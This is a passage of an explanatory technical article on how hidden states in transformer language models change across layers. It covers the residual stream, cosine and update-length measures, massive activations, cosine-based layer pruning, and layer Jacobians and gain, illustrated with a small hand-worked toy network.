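# Hidden-State Trajectories Across Network Depth: Measuring Layer-to-Layer Change, Stability and Influence on the Output

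## What a hidden-state trajectory is and how it is recorded

A deep neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer is a function with its own trained weights that takes in a vector of numbers and passes a new one to the next layer. The vector produced by a given layer for a given input is a hidden state. Anyone with access to the weights can run the network once, record the hidden state after every layer, and treat the sequence as a path through a space that usually has several thousand dimensions. That path is the input's depth trajectory. Researchers study it because the output alone doesn't show which layers contributed most to the result or how easily the result could have been different.

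Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector, the embedding, for each one. It then passes one hidden state per token through every layer and converts the last token's final state into probabilities for the next token.

### The residual stream

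A transformer layer does not replace the state it receives. It adds to it, twice. The first addition comes from attention, the sublayer that moves information between tokens: for each token it computes a weighted mix of vectors derived from the other tokens' states (in a language model, only from earlier tokens and the token itself). The second comes from the MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write layer $\ell$ of the common "pre-norm" design as

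$$a_\ell = \mathrm{Attention}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)), \qquad \hat h_\ell = h_\ell + a_\ell,$$

$$m_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat h_\ell)), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = \hat h_\ell + m_\ell.$$

The function Norm rescales each token's vector to a standard size before it enters the sublayer. The trajectory starts at the embedding, $h_0$. After the last of $L$ layers, the network normalises $h_L$, multiplies it by an output matrix and converts the resulting scores into probabilities.

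The running vector $h$ is called the residual stream, a concept Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Both sublayers only add to the stream, so subtracting the state before a layer from the state after it gives exactly what the layer added: $h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell = a_\ell + m_\ell$. This difference is the layer's update, and the step from one state to the next is a layer transition.

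Whether the difference between successive states equals the layer's own contribution depends on where the model normalises. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two alternatives to pre-norm. Early transformers normalised after the addition, so the difference also includes a rescaling of everything already in the stream. A newer design, used in OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, normalises both the input and the output of each sublayer. The update is still a plain difference, but normalising the output limits its size. For this design, Kan and colleagues prove that the typical size of the final state's entries grows at most linearly with the number of layers, whereas their bound for pre-norm models trained with weight decay is exponential. These are upper bounds, and a given model may stay far below them. Still, raw distances measured in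 a pre-norm Llama model and in a Gemma 3 model are not directly comparable.

### One token across layers, or one layer across tokens

*Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) represents the depth trajectory as $(h_0, h_1, \ldots, h_L)$, a sequence of $L+1$ states joined by $L$ transitions within a single forward pass.

In work on language models, "trajectory" can also mean the sequence of states at one fixed layer as the model generates text, taking the newest token's state at each step. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, call this the horizontal trajectory and the path through the layers the vertical one. A vertical trajectory has a fixed number of steps, each with different weights. A horizontal trajectory continues for as long as the answer does, and the same network produces every step, with one discrete token chosen between steps. Much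 of the chaotic divergence that Jaca and colleagues report comes from this token choice. Two slightly different runs stay close until their tokens first differ, and then they jump apart. No token is chosen between layers, so a finding about one kind of trajectory does not carry over to the other.

Damirchi and colleagues join the updates from all layers and tokens into one sequence, with the first token's updates in layer order, then the second token's, and so on. This gives $N \times L$ vectors for $N$ tokens and $L$ layers. Such a sequence can be a useful input to a classifier, but no layer of the network computes the step from the last layer of one token to the first layer of the next.

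### Choices in making the record

A prompt of 200 tokens has 200 depth trajectories, and researchers must choose which to keep. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, keep only the last token's trajectory, which ends in the next-token prediction. This leaves out the computation at earlier positions, except for what attention carries to the last one. Others average the states over all tokens. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) computes its measures both ways. When Damirchi and colleagues tested whether simple measures of motion could separate right answers from wrong ones, the last-token and token-averaged versions both did worse than the full unrolled sequence, though this result covers only one task.

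Averaging across positions can also mislead, because many language models develop a very large hidden state at the first position, which often holds a special marker for the beginning of the text. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, found that in Llama 3.1 8B the norm (the length of the vector) at this position reaches about 310 times its usual size at layer 2. In an average over 300 tokens, a vector that long outweighs all the others combined.

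Their study shows how far this can shift a result. They compress the similarities between layers into one number, the effective depth:

$$D_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} s_{ij}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity, between 0 and 1, of the states after layers $i$ and $j$. It is one divided by the average similarity over all pairs of layers, each layer's pairing with itself included. The number equals $L$ if the states have nothing in common and 1 if they are all alike. As a yardstick Gahtan and colleagues use an idealised network whose updates are entirely unrelated to one another, for which $D_{\mathrm{eff}} = 2L/(L+1)$, or about 1.94 at 32 layers. Llama 3.1 8B scores 1.47 when they average over tokens, which is 24% below the yardstick. The table gives this gap for four of their sixteen models under three ways of reading the same network; a negative gap means that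 the states are more varied than in the idealised case.

| Model | Peak size of first token's state, relative to usual | Average over tokens | Second token only | Average after normalising each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 310× | 23.9% | 41.0% | 41.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11× | −17.0% | 41.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 3.4× | 40.9% | 16.4% | 44.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.5× | 41.2% | 34.5% | 41.1% |

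This choice determines the sign of the result for Gemma 3 12B. Reading only the second token is a crude remedy because it discards the rest of the passage along with the first token, and in a language model the second token's hidden state depends only on the first two tokens. That may be why the result for Qwen3.5 9B moves so far in the other direction, even though its first token is unremarkable. Normalising each token before averaging changes less, since it keeps every token and removes only the differences in vector length. With this method, the results for the four models fall within ten percentage points of each other.

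Even for a single token, one must also decide whether to normalise the state before recording it. One reason to do so is that the sublayers receive $\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)$ rather than $h_\ell$. The most common version of Norm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, so two states that differ only in length give the next sublayer the same input. But the stream carries the length forward, and the longer the state, the less an update of a given size can turn it. Csordás and colleagues observed that the stream grows rapidly across the layers of Llama 3.1 70B, so a raw record mixes growth with change of direction. Normalising separates the two, but the difference between two normalised states is no longer the vector that the layer added.

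Records also differ in how closely their recording points are spaced. Fernando and Guitchounts read the stream of Llama 3.1 8B before every attention sublayer and again before every MLP, so its 32 layers yield 64 recording points of 4,096 numbers each. These points give 63 transitions and leave out the last MLP's update. A record by whole layers has 33 states if it includes the embedding, or 32 if it leaves the embedding out, as Gahtan and colleagues do. The finer record shows changes within a layer that a whole-layer record can miss. For example, if an MLP undoes half of what attention has just written, the whole layer's update is short even though both sublayers changed the stream. The steps in the finer record alternate between attention and MLP, so comparing neighbouring steps means comparing the two kinds of sublayer. In Fernando and Guitchounts's record, states on either side of an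 attention sublayer were consistently more alike than states on either side of an MLP.

One can also keep only the updates, as Damirchi and colleagues do to remove content that persists from layer to layer, such as the token's identity. Gahtan and colleagues give another reason for caution with states, which is that addition alone produces a smooth path, whatever the layers are doing. In their idealised network, no two updates have anything in common, yet states $i$ and $j$ (with $i$ the earlier) have similarity $i/j$, or 0.97 for layers 31 and 32.

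### Depth as time

Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from the theory of dynamical systems, which studies how a state changes over time under a fixed rule. The link is a piece of algebra. Given a differential equation $dx/dt = f(x, t)$, Euler's method approximates its solution by small straight steps:

$$x(t + \Delta t) = x(t) + \Delta t\, f(x(t), t).$$

An Euler step becomes the residual update when $\Delta t = 1$ and the layer number replaces $t$. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) credits the idea to Ruthotto and Haber's 2020 work on residual networks, while *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites papers from 2017 and 2018. In Kan and colleagues' version for transformers, the layer index is an artificial time, the sublayer outputs are velocities, and each layer covers two consecutive time intervals, one for attention and one for the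 MLP. This is strictly a splitting method, which advances two parts of an equation in turn. *Neural ODE Transformers* (Tong, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a true Euler step would need attention and the MLP to read the same state in parallel.

Many results from the theory behind this algebra assume that the same rule applies at every step, but each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so the rule changes. *Neural ODEs as the Deep Limit of ResNets with constant weights* (2019) makes this assumption, as its title indicates. Tong and colleagues object to a line of theory in which tokens gather into a few clusters as depth increases, because it assumes that layers share weights. When they simulated 40 tokens in three dimensions, clusters formed under shared weights but not when the weights grew with depth, as they did in their own trained model. Terms such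 as "attractor" strictly describe the repeated application of one rule, so they are at best loose descriptions of a transformer's layers.

Llama 3.1 8B also takes only 32 steps, while classical measures of stability describe behaviour in the limit of infinitely many. Those 32 steps need not approximate a smooth curve. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Sander, Ablin and Peyré, 2022) bounds the distance between a residual network's hidden states and the solution of the matching differential equation. The two are close when neighbouring layers compute similar functions. Sander et al. prove that training preserves this similarity, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of layers, for networks with linear residual functions and a small initial loss. A language model's sublayers are far from linear. Its layers can be written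 as Euler steps, but the claim that they approximate a continuous flow needs separate evidence.

Attention makes a token's next hidden state depend on other tokens as well as its own current state. Two tokens could therefore have the same state at layer 10 and different states at layer 11 if their contexts differ. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) accounts for this by treating the attention output as an outside input $u_\ell$, which gives a "controlled depth recurrence."

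$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + u_\ell + m_\ell(x_\ell + u_\ell),$$

where $m_\ell$ now includes the normalisation that precedes the MLP. The input is not wholly from outside, since the token's own state helps to determine what attention fetches. The rigorous alternative is to take the states of all tokens together as one large state. For 500 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B that means about two million numbers per layer, and most studies settle for the single token.

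### Three questions and a toy network

How far a layer transition moves the state can be computed from the recorded path alone, as a distance or an angle between two recorded vectors. A transition is stable if a slight difference in the incoming state would shrink rather than grow. Testing this requires information about states the network did not visit, which comes from either a second run or the layer's derivatives, which make up its Jacobian matrix. A transition's influence on the output depends on all the computation after it, and the direct test is to leave out the layer's update (layer skipping) and see whether the output changes. People easily confuse these three properties, as when they call a layer important because it moves the state far.

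A network small enough to work through by hand keeps them apart. Its state has three coordinates, $(x, y, z)$, its output is the final value of $y$, and it starts at $(1, 0, 0)$. It has three transitions, each with its own rule:

| Transition | Rule | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | add $0.1x$ to $y$ | $(1, 0.1, 0)$ |
| 2 | add $2x$ to $z$ | $(1, 0.1, 2)$ |
| 3 | multiply $y$ by 10 | $(1, 1, 2)$ |

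The depth trajectory is $(1, 0, 0)$, $(1, 0.1, 0)$, $(1, 0.1, 2)$, $(1, 1, 2)$, and the output is 1. The updates are $(0, 0.1, 0)$, $(0, 0, 2)$ and $(0, 0.9, 0)$. Transition 3 multiplies $y$ by 10, which is the same as adding $9y$ to it, so all three transitions have the residual form of a transformer layer, though the network has only one token and no normalisation. Transition 1 adds a small amount to the coordinate that becomes the output. Transition 2 adds a much larger amount to $z$, which affects neither transition 3 nor the output. Transition 3 depends only on $y$ and amplifies any error in it along with the rest of its value.

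## How far each layer moves the hidden state

The most direct measure of a layer's movement is the length of the vector it adds. If the update is $\Delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$, its length $\|\Delta_\ell\|$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An update of length 5 is large for a state of length 10 and tiny for a state of length 1,000, so researchers often use the relative length instead:

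$$\rho_\ell = \frac{\|\Delta_\ell\|}{\|h_\ell\|}.$$

The cosine score sets length aside and compares only the directions of the states before and after the layer:

$$B_\ell = 1 - \frac{h_\ell \cdot h_{\ell+1}}{\|h_\ell\|\,\|h_{\ell+1}\|}.$$

It is 0 if the two states point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. One can also take the cosine between the update and the state that receives it,

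$$c_\ell = \frac{\Delta_\ell \cdot h_\ell}{\|\Delta_\ell\|\,\|h_\ell\|},$$

which is positive if the update points partly along the state and negative if it points partly against it.

The toy network with coordinates $(x, y, z)$ gives these values:

| Transition | Update length | Relative length | Cosine score | Update–state cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (adds $0.1x$ to $y$) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0 |
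| 2 (adds $2x$ to $z$) | 2 | 1.99 | 0.551 | 0 |
| 3 (multiplies $y$ by 10) | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.070 | 0.045 |

Transition 2 has the highest update length, relative length and cosine score, although its change to $z$ never affects the output. Transition 3 makes $y$ ten times larger, but its cosine score is only 0.070 because $z$ is already 2, which keeps the direction of the state nearly fixed.

Update length doesn't account for the size of the state or the direction of the change. Relative length accounts for the state's size but not the direction of the change. The cosine score doesn't measure stretching, so a layer that exactly doubles the state has a cosine score of 0, even though its relative length is 1. The update–state cosine doesn't depend on the size of the update, so a tiny update can score as high as a very large one.

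The cosine score follows from the relative length and the update–state cosine. Expanding the dot product gives

$$B_\ell = 1 - \frac{1 + \rho_\ell c_\ell}{\sqrt{1 + 2\rho_\ell c_\ell + \rho_\ell^2}}.$$

For a short update at right angles to the state, the cosine score is close to $\rho_\ell^2/2$. Halving the relative length therefore cuts the score to a quarter, and an update a fifth as long as the state scores only 0.02. Csordás and colleagues found that neighbouring states in Llama 3.1 70B often have cosine similarities close to 1. They attributed this to anisotropy, the tendency of a transformer's hidden states to point in a narrow range of directions. A simpler explanation, based on the formula, is that adding even a fairly long update barely changes the state's direction.

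### Path length and turning angle

Adding up the update lengths gives the path length. The turning angle compares each update with the next:

$$\text{path length} = \sum_{\ell} \|\Delta_\ell\|, \qquad \theta_\ell = \arccos \frac{\Delta_\ell \cdot \Delta_{\ell+1}}{\|\Delta_\ell\|\,\|\Delta_{\ell+1}\|}.$$

The toy network's path length is 3.0, while the straight-line distance from its first state to its last is 2.24. Path length ignores the order and direction of the updates, and a few large updates can make up most of it. It also depends on how often the state is recorded, because recording only after each full layer misses any part of the attention update that the MLP then cancels.

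Both turning angles in the toy network are 90°. The turning angle compares only successive updates, so it doesn't show that the first and third updates are parallel. It also ignores the lengths of the updates. Whether an angle counts as a sharp turn depends on the number of dimensions. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, which puts them within a degree of a right angle. Unrelated updates would therefore turn the path by about 90° at every step, so only angles well away from 90° need explaining.

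### Why the state gets longer

All these measures are hard to compare across depth because the residual stream usually grows as it passes through the network. The reason is visible in the expansion of the new state's squared length:

$$\|h_{\ell+1}\|^2 = \|h_\ell\|^2 + 2\,h_\ell \cdot \Delta_\ell + \|\Delta_\ell\|^2.$$

The last term is never negative, so the state can shrink only if the update points against it strongly enough to make the middle term negative and larger in magnitude than the last. According to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), addition alone creates a geometric bias towards longer states. In the paper's experiments, hidden states in standard residual models were up to 120 times as long as those in a design built to avoid this bias.

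*ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts from an earlier result on pre-norm transformers with random initial weights. After $L$ layers, the expected squared length of a state with $d$ entries lies between $(1 + L/2)d$ and $(1 + 3L/2)d$, so the length grows roughly as $\sqrt{L}$. The updates do not grow with it, because each sublayer receives a normalised input. Even before training, later layers therefore tend to change the state by a smaller fraction of its length.

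In the idealised network that Gahtan and colleagues used for comparison, the state after $\ell$ equally long, unrelated updates has a cosine of $\sqrt{\ell/(\ell+1)}$ with the next state. The cosine score, which is one minus this cosine, falls from 0.29 at $\ell = 1$ to 0.016 at $\ell = 31$, even though every update is the same length. Pre-norm addition produces this decline by default, so a cosine score that falls with depth is not evidence that the later layers do less.

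The hidden state in trained models can grow much faster than this. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that its mean length in Llama 3.2 1B rises from 9.26 to 941.86 between recording points 0 and 31. (The model has 16 layers, so the points are presumably sublayers.) The paper describes the growth as exponential and attributes it to updates that align with the state. But its growth formula drops the middle term of the expansion, which is correct only for updates at right angles to the state. Exponential growth requires updates to lengthen in proportion to the state. A hundredfold rise over 31 steps is about 16% per step.

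Some newer designs limit the growth. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists several of them, including one that multiplies each block's normalised input by $1/\sqrt{\ell+1}$.

Because of this growth, normalising the states can reverse a comparison between two layers. Suppose an early layer adds an update of length 2 to a state of length 10, and a late layer adds an update of length 10 to a state of length 100, both at right angles to the state. The late update is five times as long, but it turns its state by only 5.7°, while the early update turns its state by 11.3°. With every state scaled to length 1, the early layer moves the state by 0.197 and the late layer by 0.100.

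Both readings are correct, but they describe different effects of an update. The next sublayer receives a normalised state, so the angle describes how much its input has changed. The final state is the sum of the embedding and all the updates, so the late update contributes a vector five times as long as the other, provided no other layer cancels or reinforces either one.

### Longer updates, smaller contributions

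Measurements on Llama models show this reversal. Fernando and Guitchounts measured update length, which they call velocity, in Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages from WikiText-2. The length stays roughly level through the early layers and then rises, most steeply in the last third of the network. MLP updates are consistently longer than attention updates. They take the rise, together with the growth of the activations and the correlations between layers, as a sign that the network amplifies certain directions in its later layers.

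In the same record, the cosine similarity between successive states also rises with depth, so the late steps change the state's direction less than the early ones even though they are longer. This can happen only if the state lengthens faster than the updates do. "Acceleration" therefore describes the raw path accurately but is misleading about the direction of the state.

Csordás and colleagues measured relative length in Llama 3.1 70B on ten school-level maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset. Relative length holds fairly steady through the first half of the network, drops sharply near the middle and rises again in the last few layers. The drop is largest for attention. They found a similar drop in Llama 3.1 8B, the model in which Fernando and Guitchounts saw update lengths increase.

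The two studies used different texts and tokens, but their results are compatible. If the updates become four times as long between two layers while the state becomes ten times as long, the relative length falls by 60%. The relative length rises in the last few layers, which means that the updates there grow by a larger factor than the state does.

Csordás and colleagues explain why later layers tend to make smaller updates relative to the length of the hidden state. At the start of training, all sublayers produce outputs of the same expected length. Later sublayers would have to learn larger weights to match the growth of the hidden state, but most training includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights towards zero. This explains a gradual decline with depth, but not a sudden one. If all updates had the same length and were at right angles to each other, their relative length would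 fall as $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, which is only about 12% between layers 35 and 45 of an 80-layer network such as Llama 3.1 70B. The sharp drop therefore suggests that layers in the second half of the network behave differently.

Not all transformers show this drop, though. In the Qwen 3 models that Csordás and colleagues tested, the contributions of later layers shrink less than in Llama, especially in the 14B model. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers contribute less than the late ones.

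An average over tokens can also hide large differences between them. A sublayer reads a normalised state, so its output cannot adjust to the length of a particular token's state. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* points out that a layer can match the length of the stream only on average. A token with an unusually long state will therefore receive an update that is short relative to that state.

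### Writing, strengthening and erasing

The cosine between a layer's update and the hidden state also changes sign at mid-depth. Csordás and colleagues interpret this cosine in terms of features, which are directions in the hidden state that each represent a piece of information. If features are at right angles to one another, an update with a cosine of zero writes a new feature, one with a positive cosine strengthens existing features, and one with a negative cosine erases them.

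In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine starts near zero in the first layer, is mostly positive for the next few layers, and is then largely negative for the rest of the first half. Near the middle it switches abruptly to positive, at about the depth where relative length drops. The other Llama and Qwen models tested show a consistent pattern. The researchers interpret this to mean that the network first removes information and then, from the middle onwards, reinforces what is already there.

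They attach two caveats to this reading. First, many researchers believe that transformers store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Features then cannot all be at right angles to each other, so an update that writes one feature will also point slightly along or against others. Second, a layer may do several things at once. If it erases an old feature and writes a new one, the new one does not show up in the cosine.

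The cosine between a state and its update can be misleading even when the features are orthogonal. Suppose a state holds two features, of strength 3 and 1, and an update adds $1/3$ to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. The update strengthens the first feature, erases the second and writes nothing new. But the contributions to the dot product are $+1$ and $-1$, so the cosine is exactly zero, and by the rule the layer would count as having written something new.

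The change in the cosine's sign is sounder as a fact about geometry, and it helps explain why the hidden state grows. With a relative length of 0.3 and a cosine of $-0.2$, an update shortens the state by 1.5%. With the same relative length and a cosine of $+0.2$, it lengthens the state by 10%. When updates begin to point along the state, the state grows faster, which lowers the relative length of later updates. The drop in relative length and the sign change are therefore partly the same event and should not count as two independent pieces of evidence for a new phase.

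### A few very large coordinates

Two coordinates can account for nearly all of a hidden state's length. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, called such entries massive activations. They loosely defined them as entries whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the hidden state. In LLaMA2 7B, they occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest was 2,622, while the median was 0.2.

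In LLaMA2 7B, massive activations appear suddenly after layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30, and then shrink. In LLaMA2 13B, they appear at layer 4. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) contrasts these models with Phi-2 and OPT, where the large values build up over many layers.

A few very large entries can dominate step measures. In a state with two entries of 2,600 and 1,500 and another 4,094 entries of about 0.5, the two large entries account for almost all of the length, which is about 3,000. If a layer left those two alone and replaced all the others with unrelated values, the cosine score would be only 0.0001. A layer that creates the two large entries scores close to 1 and makes an update about 3,000 long. The path at such a token therefore has one very large step near the start, little apparent change over many layers, and another large step near the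 end.

How much a single token affects the average depends on the measure. Over 300 tokens, one token with a cosine score of 1 adds only 0.003 to the average score, while one with an update of length 3,000 adds 10 to the average update length. An ordinary state in this example has length 32, so an ordinary update would probably be shorter than that.

Subtracting the average state does not remove the problem of massive activations, even though they vary little from text to text relative to their size. Sun and colleagues found that the largest one in LLaMA2 7B averaged 2,556.8 over 100 sequences, with a standard deviation of 141, while ordinary coordinates had standard deviations below 1. The same coordinate would therefore still dominate after subtraction.

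It is safer to leave these coordinates out of the calculation, or to report the measure both with and without them. In LLaMA2 7B, accuracy depends on the large values being present, but almost not at all on their variation. When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations to zero at layer 2, the model's average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they set the activations to their average values instead, accuracy was 68.94%.

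The way massive activations form is another reason not to equate a large step with a large amount of computation. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single coordinate of the input to one MLP controls whether massive activations appear. If the coordinate's value is extreme enough (high in some models, low in others), the MLP's output reduces to a mixture of a few columns of its final weight matrix, and those columns already have the shape of a massive activation. The largest step on a token's path can therefore be a nearly fixed vector whose appearance depends on one coordinate.

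The coordinates that carry the large values differ between models, and even between training runs of the same model. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three runs of Pythia 410M with different random seeds. The three largest coordinates in one run did not overlap with those in another. A list of coordinates to exclude therefore has to come from the particular model under study.

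McClendon and colleagues also show that raw length partly depends on training settings, so two models with the same architecture can have different update lengths. They resumed training from a point near the peak of the massive activations. The median size of the coordinates kept rising without weight decay but fell by 11% with it, even at a constant learning rate. The peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the weight-decay coefficient, so quadrupling the coefficient would roughly halve it. They took these measurements at the token where the large values occur, and ordinary tokens may respond differently.

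A rising ratio of the largest coordinate to the median does not show that the largest coordinate is growing. McClendon and colleagues observed the ratio rising while the largest coordinate was falling, because the median fell faster.

They argue that the hidden state's size matters little in the forward computation of a pre-norm network, since each sublayer receives a normalised state. This is right when all coordinates grow in proportion. When a single coordinate grows, normalisation shrinks the others, and the state's direction changes until that coordinate dominates, after which further growth makes little difference. The normalisation step also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and McClendon and colleagues report that the gains for large coordinates, as a group, are suppressed. A cosine between raw states therefore gives those coordinates more weight than the next sublayer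 does, which is one way these measures depend on the choice of coordinates.

The choice of formula can reduce the influence of extreme values. *SimDiff* (2026) compares the average squared change per coordinate with the average absolute change. For an update with one entry of 1,000 and 4,095 entries of 0.5, the large entry accounts for 99.9% of the squared total and 33% of the absolute total. The large entry still has a disproportionate effect on the absolute measure, but the other entries together contribute about two-thirds of the total.

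### From pruning layers to labelling them

Men and colleagues introduced the cosine score, under the name Block Influence, to decide which layers to delete when making a language model smaller. They ran unlabelled text through a model, averaged the score over texts and tokens, and removed the layers with the lowest values. They reasoned that a layer changes the hidden state little if its output points in the same direction as its input. They also found that an older measure was highly competitive with the score. That measure, a relative length that other researchers proposed in 2023, divides by the state after the layer rather than before it.

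Men and colleagues knew that pre-norm addition raises similarity. They derived the effect for untrained networks and trained a pre-norm and a post-norm model to compare the two. Similarity was higher in the pre-norm model, but the comparison covers only early training because the post-norm model's training broke down after about 26 billion tokens. They interpreted the high similarity as a sign of redundancy in the deeper layers.

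*Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) argues for cosine similarity over distances and dot products. Hidden states grow with depth, which makes distances smaller in early layers and dot products larger in deep ones, whatever the layers do. Cosine similarity is unaffected by the length of either state, but it depends on the length of the update relative to the state, and that ratio falls as states grow. This growth therefore biases both measures, making late layers look too active by distance and not active enough by cosine similarity.

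In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) divide the layers of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B into three stages, which turn language into concepts, reason, and turn the result back into language. Within the reasoning stage, they label a layer "idle" if the hidden states before and after it have a cosine similarity above about 95%. In one of their plots, the idle layers are 23 to 28.

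A 95% similarity threshold is easy to pass, because an update at right angles to the state can be almost a third as long as the state without taking the similarity below 95%. In the idealised network, all layers from the eleventh onwards would count as idle. Some of the layers that Shao and colleagues identify may still be idle, but the similarity alone cannot establish this. Removal experiments are needed to test whether a model can do without such layers, and *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) found that the cosine score does not reliably predict their results.

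In *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared every pair of layers, not only neighbours, by computing the cosine between the states entering them, token by token. Their results average about 0.45 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.64 for Qwen3 14B. They conclude that redundancy is concentrated among nearby layers in Llama and spread more widely in Qwen, but caution that similar states do not imply that two layers perform the same function.

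In the idealised network with 32 states, the average similarity over all pairs of states is about 0.67, slightly above the value for Qwen3 14B, so similarity this high does not require any layer to repeat another's work. Llama 3.1 8B departs from the idealised case. Its lower value is consistent with a residual stream that grows quickly enough for late updates to outweigh early ones.

*Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) also compares every pair of layers, on the grounds that comparing only neighbours reveals too little of the structure. But it first averages the hidden states over all positions in a text, so the first-token distortion that Gahtan and colleagues found could affect its results.

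## How small disturbances grow or shrink from layer to layer

A layer's derivatives determine whether it enlarges or shrinks a small disturbance. Write a layer as $h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell)$, where $f_\ell$ computes the update, and add a tiny disturbance $\delta_\ell$ to the incoming state. To a first approximation, the outgoing state changes by

$$\delta_{\ell+1} = J_\ell\,\delta_\ell, \qquad J_\ell = I + \frac{\partial f_\ell}{\partial h_\ell}.$$

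The matrix $J_\ell$ is the layer Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which coordinate $i$ of the outgoing state changes with coordinate $j$ of the incoming state. The identity matrix $I$ comes from the residual connection, which carries the disturbance forward unchanged. The other term gives the change that the disturbance causes in the update.

Each layer acts on the disturbance that the previous layer passes on, so the Jacobians multiply:

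$$\delta_L = P\,\delta_0, \qquad P = J_{L-1} \cdots J_1 J_0.$$

Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026) obtain the same product in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* by treating the layers of a residual network as Euler steps.

### Gain and the Lyapunov exponent

A Jacobian turns the sphere of all disturbances of length 1 into an ellipsoid. The half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes are the singular values, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \ldots$, and the largest is the gain. Each singular value has an input direction and an output direction. The Jacobian turns a disturbance along the input direction into one along the output direction and multiplies its length by the singular value.

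The finite-time Lyapunov exponent converts the gain across $n$ layers into an average growth rate per layer:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{n} \ln \sigma_1(P).$$

An exponent of 0.1 means that the most sensitive disturbance grows by about 10.5% per layer. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the classical Lyapunov exponent does not exist for a transformer, because it is the limit of this exponent over infinitely many steps and a transformer has finitely many layers.

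The toy network with coordinates $(x, y, z)$ has these values:

| Transition | Gain | Eigenvalues of the Jacobian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (adds $0.1x$ to $y$) | 1.05 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 (adds $2x$ to $z$) | 2.41 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 (multiplies $y$ by 10) | 10 | 10, 1, 1 |
| All three in sequence | 10.05 | 10, 1, 1 |

The exponent for the whole network is $\ln(10.05)/3$, or about 0.77 per layer. Multiplying the three separate gains gives 25.4, an upper bound on the whole network's gain. A network reaches that bound if each layer's most stretched output direction is the next layer's most stretched input direction. This network falls short because transition 2 stretches disturbances towards $z$, while transition 3 stretches only $y$.

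A transition's gain doesn't depend on how far it moves the state. If $y$ were 0 on entering transition 3, the state would not move, but the gain would still be 10. A high gain doesn't imply influence on the output either. Transition 2 more than doubles some disturbances, but the increase goes into $z$, which doesn't affect the output.

The gain also doesn't account for the growth of the state itself. The toy network's state lengthens from 1 to 2.45, so a disturbance grows by a factor of at most about 4.1 relative to the state. In Llama 3.2 1B, the mean length of the state rises about a hundredfold, so a disturbance that grew tenfold would end up a tenth as large relative to the state. This relative size matters more for the prediction, because the model normalises the final state before computing its output. Kan and colleagues use "forward stability" to mean limited growth of the state, so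 a network can be unstable in their sense while disturbances shrink relative to the state.

### Why eigenvalues mislead

An eigenvalue of a matrix $J$ is a number $\mu$ for which some direction $v$ satisfies $Jv = \mu v$, so the matrix rescales $v$ without turning it. A layer may still stretch some disturbances even if all its eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in absolute value, because eigenvalues don't determine how much a matrix stretches other directions. For example, the eigenvalues of transition 2 are all 1, but it turns the disturbance $(0.92, 0, 0.38)$, of length 1, into $(0.92, 0, 2.23)$, of length 2.41.

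Eigenvalues give the correct gain for normal matrices, those with $JJ^\top = J^\top J$, because the singular values of these matrices are the absolute values of their eigenvalues. Their eigenvectors are at right angles to one another. Transition 2 is non-normal. It takes a disturbance in $x$ and writes an enlarged copy into $z$, but nothing flows back from $z$ to $x$, so the copying does not change the eigenvalues.

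In a system that repeats one rule, eigenvalues do determine the long-run outcome. The matrix

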